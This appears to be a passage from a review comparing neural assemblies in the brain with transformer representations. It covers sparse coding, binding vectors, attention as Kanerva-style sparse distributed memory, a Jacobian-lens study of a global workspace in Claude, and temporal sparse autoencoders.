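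With enough noise, many neurons came to respond to small oriented edges, as simple cells in visual cortex do. Others responded to a spot surrounded by a contrasting ring, a pattern also found in the visual system. The networks remained sparse after the researchers gradually removed the noise, so maintaining the learned code did not require noise.

This makes noise a plausible shared cause, because neurons in the brain are also noisy, but it does not show that noise is why the brain's code is sparse. Olshausen and Field obtained similar receptive fields by penalizing activity, and that penalty could represent the energy that spikes use. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) cites an estimate that spikes use about 20% of the brain's energy. Both models also learned from natural photographs, which contain many edges. We cannot determine from the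 receptive fields alone how much each factor contributes in the brain.

It is also unclear whether the explanation applies to language models. Bricken notes that up to 90% of the neurons in the later MLP layers of some transformers are inactive at any one time. Interference between features could act like noise and favor such sparsity, but the experiment with photographs did not test this.

### A common framework and its assumptions

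Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, propose one account for brains and artificial networks. Klindt also worked on the 2023 comparison, Longon and colleagues' study and the April 2026 analysis, so these are not fully independent sources of support. The framework has three steps:

1. **Identifiability.** Assume that a set of underlying variables, such as which objects are present, generates the data. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify the data represents these variables up to a linear transformation.
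2. **Sparse recovery.** If only a few variables are active at once, sparse coding can recover them from that linear mixture, even when there are more variables than neurons.
3. **Interpretability measures.** Since nobody knows the true variables, researchers test whether people can make sense of the recovered ones.

The first two steps are not yet compatible. As Klindt and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the framework, the theorem behind the first step assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables. In superposition, the network has fewer. The theorem also requires the network to reach the lowest possible classification loss, and many of the related proofs assume dense variables on a sphere rather than sparse ones. A real network may come close enough to these conditions for the conclusion to hold, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Applying the theorem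 to the brain would also require evidence that the brain solves a comparable classification problem.

Even perfect recovery would leave out some information. If a network represents a scene as the sum of its parts, "a blue triangle and a red square" has the same representation as "a red triangle and a blue square", because both contain blue, red, a triangle and a square. The network needs another way to record which color belongs to which shape.

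Sparse recovery has the problems with encoders and unstable latents described earlier. The interpretability step also assumes that the true variables are easier for people to understand than mixtures of them. People's judgments also depend on context. A person thinking of fruit would pick "android" as the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android", while a person thinking of operating systems would pick "orange". Directions in an untrained vision network were already easier to interpret than its neurons, so a good interpretability score does not show that a network has learned the variables.

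A method can give similar results for a brain and a network that work differently. If both were shown the same photographs, the method may be picking up regularities in the photographs. Researchers can check this by applying the method to the raw pixels and to an untrained network.

Two systems can also share a statistical property without sharing a code. In 2023, Klindt and colleagues found that the variance of a vision network's activity is spread across dimensions much as it is in mouse visual cortex, with both following a power law. But, as explained earlier, on-or-off features can produce the same power law as continuously varying ones.

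The same groups of active neurons can have different causes in brains and transformers. Brain neurons may fire together because they excite one another, whereas MLP neurons in one layer are active together only because of their inputs. A sparse autoencoder will learn the same latent for both groups if their activity values are the same.

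## Time, recurrence and plasticity: where transformers differ

An assembly behaves over time in ways that a list of its neurons doesn't capture. The neurons can keep each other firing after a stimulus ends, their spikes arrive in a particular order, and the connections between them change with use. A transformer has none of these properties in their biological form, but it has other mechanisms that serve some of the same functions.

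### Recurrence through depth and text

When a transformer processes a token, activity passes through each layer once, and the MLP neurons within a layer are not connected to each other, so they cannot keep each other firing. In the assembly calculus, by contrast, an assembly forms because an area's output returns to the same area over many time steps.

Depth can replace some of this repetition. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, points out that a feedforward network can reproduce a recurrent one for as many time steps as it has layers. The recurrent network is the special case in which every layer has the same weights. A transformer could therefore contain something like a self-exciting assembly, spread across successive layers as similar groups. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer would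 capture only one step of it.

Computations that need more than one pass through the layers have to go through the text. The model writes a token, and at the next position that token passes through all the layers again. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so each step passes on little information this way. Attention also passes internal activations to later positions, but never to a lower layer. Layer 20 at a new position can use what earlier positions computed before layer 20, but not what they computed in layer 40. If a result first appears in the last layer, the early layers at the next position can receive it only as a written token.

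### Time scales and synchrony

The time scale of an assembly can depend on what the animal is doing. Russo and Durstewitz found assemblies with time scales from about 30 to 1,500 milliseconds in CA1, part of the rat hippocampus. Only the faster assemblies appeared while the rats explored freely. Those slower than 100 milliseconds appeared when the rats had to alternate between two choices after a delay. Some assemblies at 30 to 50 milliseconds represented places, while the slower ones tended to represent longer events, such as receiving a reward, wherever they happened. From these results and the differences between brain regions described earlier, Russo and Durstewitz concluded that the cortex has no universal coding scheme.

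Timing can also carry information that spike counts don't. Suppose neurons A, B, C and D each fire five spikes within 100 milliseconds. A might fire in step with B while C fires in step with D, or A might fire with C while B fires with D. A reader that responds only to spikes less than 20 milliseconds apart could distinguish the two cases, even though each neuron's spike count is the same in both.

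A transformer's activation vector is like a list of spike counts, with one number per neuron at each token position and no finer timing. Two MLP neurons that are active at the same position therefore can't be in or out of sync within that position. One neuron can still become active a few tokens before another, but this is more like a slow change in firing rates than synchrony.

### Plasticity and drift

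Under Hebb's rule, activating an assembly strengthens the connections between its neurons. A transformer's weights change during training in response to errors in the output, rather than to the joint activity of two neurons. Developers normally freeze the weights after training, so a conversation doesn't change them.

In the brain, the neurons that carry a code can change even when the animal's surroundings stay the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, imaged the hippocampus of mice that repeatedly explored a familiar environment over several weeks. The sets of cells that represented the environment on any two days overlapped by only about 15% to 25%. The cells in the overlap kept firing in the same places and were enough to preserve an accurate code for the mouse's position.

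A neuroscientist's list of the neurons in an assembly can go out of date within days. A transformer's feature directions change only if the model is trained further, so if two autoencoders trained on the same frozen model give different latents, the difference comes from the autoencoders.

Drift over days is separate from the switching within single trials that Londei and colleagues reported. Something like this faster switching does occur in transformers, because a new context can make different neurons active together without changing the weights.

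### Attention as an associative memory

Instead of changing its weights, a transformer holds on to new information by keeping activations from earlier tokens. Attention computes a key $k_\mu$ and a value $v_\mu$ for each token $\mu$ in the context, and a query $q$ for the current one. Its output is a weighted average of the values,

$$\frac{\sum_\mu e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_\mu}\, v_\mu}{\sum_\mu e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_\mu}},$$

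in which tokens whose keys resemble the query get much larger weights. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favor the best match.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) showed that this formula is close to the reading rule of sparse distributed memory, a brain model from 1988. Pentti Kanerva designed the model to find the stored memory that best matches a noisy cue.

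1. Every neuron has a fixed address, which is a string of $n$ zeros and ones. The distance between two addresses is the number of bits in which they differ.
2. Each memory has an address and some content. Writing the memory adds its content to every neuron within $d$ bits of its address, so a neuron close to several memories holds the sum of their contents.
3. The cue is also a string of bits. Reading averages the contents of all neurons within $d$ bits of the cue. A memory counts once for every neuron that both stored it and takes part in the reading, so its weight is the overlap between two regions of the address space, one around the memory and one around the cue.
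4. This overlap shrinks almost exponentially with distance. With 64-bit addresses and $d = 11$, it falls to about 42% of its previous size when the distance grows from two bits to four, and again from four to six and from six to eight.

This carries over to attention if keys and queries have length 1 and a distance of $x$ bits corresponds to a cosine of $1 - 2x/n$. A weight that declines exponentially with distance then grows exponentially with the cosine, which gives $e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_\mu}$. In the 64-bit example, $\beta$ is about 14. Keys correspond to the addresses of memories, values to their contents, and the query to the cue.

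Kanerva's model can complete patterns. If the cue is a poorly lit picture of a known face, the first reading returns a cleaner version, and a second reading with that version as the cue can remove more noise. Each attention head performs one such reading, and later layers can in principle repeat it. This is closer to pattern completion than anything within an MLP layer, though it works across token positions.

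The derivation makes assumptions that real models only partly meet. Standard transformers do not force keys and queries to have length 1, so Bricken and Pehlevan first tested the match in a variant that does. They also assumed random memories, whereas the tokens of a text are related to each other. The exponential form also fails for distant memories, because two regions with a radius of 11 bits do not overlap when their centers are more than 22 bits apart. This matters little because such memories would get almost no weight anyway. Bricken later reported that attention heads in translation models learned values of $\beta$ between the value best for handling noisy cues and the value best for storing many memories.

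Attention resembles Kanerva's model in how it reads memories, but not in how it stores them. In Kanerva's model, a neuron holds the sum of several memories, which can interfere with each other. A transformer stores each token's key and value separately, so tokens don't interfere until attention averages their values. The transformer's memory is more exact than that of Kanerva's model, but it lasts only as long as the context.

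The brain may offer a closer parallel. Gurnee and colleagues mention theories in which it holds some items in working memory through temporary changes in synapses, without sustained firing, until a cue reactivates them. If those theories are right, sustained firing is not essential for short-term memory in the brain either.

### The binding problem

Storing activations separately also helps with the binding problem, which is the problem of tracking which properties belong together. Adding the feature directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same sum whichever color goes with which shape.

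A network with a separate feature for every combination of color and shape, such as "blue triangle", would need 10,000 features for 100 colors and 100 shapes, instead of 200. It also could not represent a new combination until it had learned a feature for it.

Some neuroscientists have proposed that the brain uses synchrony instead. In the earlier example, suppose A stands for blue, B for triangle, C for red and D for square. If A fires in step with B, and C with D, the triangle is blue. The same four neurons can represent a red triangle if A fires in step with D, and B with C.

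The best-known evidence comes from Gray, König and colleagues (1989), who recorded from pairs of sites in cat visual cortex. Neurons at the two sites fired in synchrony when a single long bar moved across the parts of the image the two sites responded to. Synchrony was weaker when two short bars moved in the same direction, and absent when they moved in opposite directions. This shows that synchrony can reflect whether two parts belong to one object, but not that the brain relies on it to bind them. Russo and Durstewitz describe a continuing and sometimes heated controversy over how precise spike timing is and how much it matters for coding.

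A language model has an easier starting point, because "blue" and "triangle" occur at different token positions and so have separate activation vectors. The model still has to connect them when someone asks about the triangle's color. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which Klindt and colleagues cite in their discussion of binding, offers an explanation. Feng and Steinhardt used texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand.

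Feng and Steinhardt found that when a language model reads that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, it adds a binding vector to the activations for "Alice" and a matching one to those for "France". It adds a different pair for "Bob" and "Thailand". When asked where Alice lives, the model retrieves the country whose binding vector matches hers. When the researchers swapped the binding vectors, the models answered that Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

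These binding vectors serve some of the function that synchrony would serve in the brain, marking which items belong together without a new feature for each combination. A list of the concepts active at one position is therefore incomplete. A researcher also has to find the binding vectors and compare them across positions.

Models may also store the same fact in more than one form. Gurnee and colleagues describe a study by Bogdan and Lindsey in which a model represented an entity's traits differently depending on whether the text was currently discussing the entity or had mentioned it earlier. Only the form for the current entity was available for answering direct questions.

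### A workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues mainly study whether information is available for an answer. They build on global workspace theory, which holds that separate, specialized systems do most of the brain's processing. In this theory, a small part of the information enters a shared workspace that many systems can read, and people can then describe that information and reason with it. The theory was developed to explain conscious access, but the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

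Gurnee and colleagues looked for workspace contents with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. They measured how a small change to it affects the final layer at the same and later positions, then averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

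Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final layer into vocabulary scores gives one direction for each token. Adding activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. The average separates a general readiness to produce a word from the effect of a particular context.

These directions outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, but only about 25 are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. They tested whether the J-space has five properties of a workspace, mostly by swapping the activity along one direction with the activity along another.

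| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport, and the researchers swap it for another before it answers | In tests across 14 categories, the new item reached the top five answers 88% of the time |
| Control | The model copies a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits | "Orange" was the lens's top word in several layers but did not appear in the output |
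| Reasoning | Swap "spider" for "ant" when the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has | The answer changed from 8 to 6, and swaps for 50 such questions worked 54% to 70% of the time, depending on the model |
| Flexible use | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | 76 of 192 swaps gave the matching answer, and 101 did at double strength |
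| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | The model named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish |

The first result is partly expected, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on the output. In a more informative test, the researchers found a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength. On questions that need an intermediate step, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the J-space fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through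 the J-space in later layers.

Sparse autoencoders learn to minimize squared error, so a low-variance part of the activations contributes little to that error, even if the model's answer depends on it.

Most of what the model does depends little on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written text can therefore do part of the J-space's work, as we would expect if generated tokens serve as a form of recurrence.

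A newer model shows the same division on the line-break task from the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, numbers did not appear in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore uses line length in two ways, and the lens detects only one of these uses.

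By the earlier definitions, the J-space is a set of units defined by a reader, which here is the model's output averaged over many contexts. Many other components also read these directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary published with the study, reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

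The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. The lens also gives no information about binding, so a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related.

### Ignition and sustained activity

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory, to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they find many parallels between the workspace in language models and the one in the brain. The contents of both are available for report, limited in number, open to many other processes and needed more for deliberate reasoning than for routine tasks. They regard the finding as a landmark, though they have an interest in the theory's success. In the same collection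 of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the results on an open-weight model.

Dehaene and Naccache were less sure about ignition. In people, a stimulus that reaches awareness causes a sudden jump in brain activity after about 250 milliseconds. The activity amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state across many brain areas. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes triggers this state and sometimes fades, so the responses fall into two separate groups. Dehaene and Naccache suggested looking for the same pattern in Claude by gradually varying the strength of the input.

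Gurnee and colleagues then filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted average of the input vectors for two country names. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the weights changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. With an even mixture, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

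This looks like ignition, but as with activation plateaus, there is a simpler explanation. A series of layers that each push a mixture slightly toward whichever country has the larger share would produce the same result. Suppose each layer turns a share $s$ of the first country into $3s^2 - 2s^3$. A share of 60% then becomes 65% after one layer, 72% after two and 97% after five. The step from logits to probabilities cannot be responsible, because the measurement uses the activations themselves.

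Such a series amplifies a signal across layers, much as a self-amplifying loop does over time, so it may serve the same purpose. But it cannot reproduce every part of ignition. In the brain, ignition also strengthens activity in the circuits that first extracted the information, and a transformer's later layers cannot affect earlier ones at the same position.

The two workspaces may also differ in capacity. Dehaene and Naccache compare the 25 active directions with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, but note that several directions may describe one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present across the middle layers at any time, and only one or two in a single layer. A change of topic cleared the contents quickly. When colors followed a list of animals, most of the animals had disappeared from the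 lens reading after the first color.

Workspace theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, mainly in the prefrontal cortex and other association areas. The J-space instead relies on superposition, with overlapping directions in units that also carry the model's other information. Dehaene and Naccache propose using large recordings from prefrontal cortex to test whether the brain also uses overlapping vectors, but they consider dedicated cell types more likely because the brain's physical constraints differ from a computer's.

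They call transformers' lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference from the brain. Loops between brain areas keep the workspace active without new input, whereas a transformer only reacts to the tokens it receives. They think depth and generated text reduce this difference but do not remove it. They also point out that conversations do not change Claude's connections, so it has no lasting memory of events.

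One of their proposals tests whether the J-space helps link events separated in time. In people, learning to link two events that are a second or two apart seems to require awareness of the link. In the version for Claude, the last word of a sequence depends on the first. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with a varying number of other words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. This does not show that anything stayed active during the gap, because attention could have retrieved the first word when the model predicted the last one.

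### Features that last longer than a token

Information about a topic often remains relevant for many tokens, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each position as a separate example. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason so many latents respond to local details, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. They reserved 20% of the latents for properties that should persist, and trained their activations to be similar at adjacent tokens.

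For the list $z_t^{(i)}$ of these latents at position $t$ of text $i$, the main part of the added penalty is

$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

where $s$ is the cosine and $j$ runs over all the texts in a training batch. The penalty is low if the latents match those at the previous token of the same text and differ from those in other texts. Latents that never changed would not satisfy it. With two texts, constant latents give a penalty of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the latents match within each text and are orthogonal between texts, it is 0.31.

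Bhalla and colleagues joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita. The most active persistent latents changed with the subject, while those of a standard design varied from token to token. This smoothness proves little by itself, because the training rewarded it. The training also rewarded latents that differed between texts, so unsurprisingly they could be used to identify which exam question a token came from.

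Identifying the question's subject, such as European history or medicine, is a better test because the training used no subject labels. Classifiers that used the temporal autoencoder's latents were clearly better at this than classifiers that used ordinary latents, and almost as good at identifying parts of speech. Ordinary latents therefore miss some information about the subject or spread it over many latents. These results do not show whether the model uses the new latents.

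*Priors in Time* (2025) identifies another problem with ordinary sparse autoencoders, which assume that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position. A model can accumulate information as a text goes on, and if the number of active concepts grows beyond what the autoencoder allows, the autoencoder has to leave some out or merge them. The proposed method uses attention over earlier activations to predict part of the current one, and applies a sparse code only to what is new. Researchers can then examine the new part to see what a word added to the context, or the predictable part to see what the model has carried forward.

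Researchers have started to apply these methods to longer reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses temporal autoencoders to study models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because these models reason over many tokens.

The Jacobian lens gives independent evidence that some content persists across positions, because the lens is not built to favor similarity between neighboring positions. In Claude's middle layers, the top word in the lens reading was still there a few tokens later much more often than chance would predict. In the early layers and the last few, the top word changed almost as often as it would if the positions had been shuffled.

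The model has to compute or retrieve persistent content again at every position, even though that content resembles sustained firing in an assembly. Attention seems to do part of this work. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at copying J-space directions between positions. In the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads.
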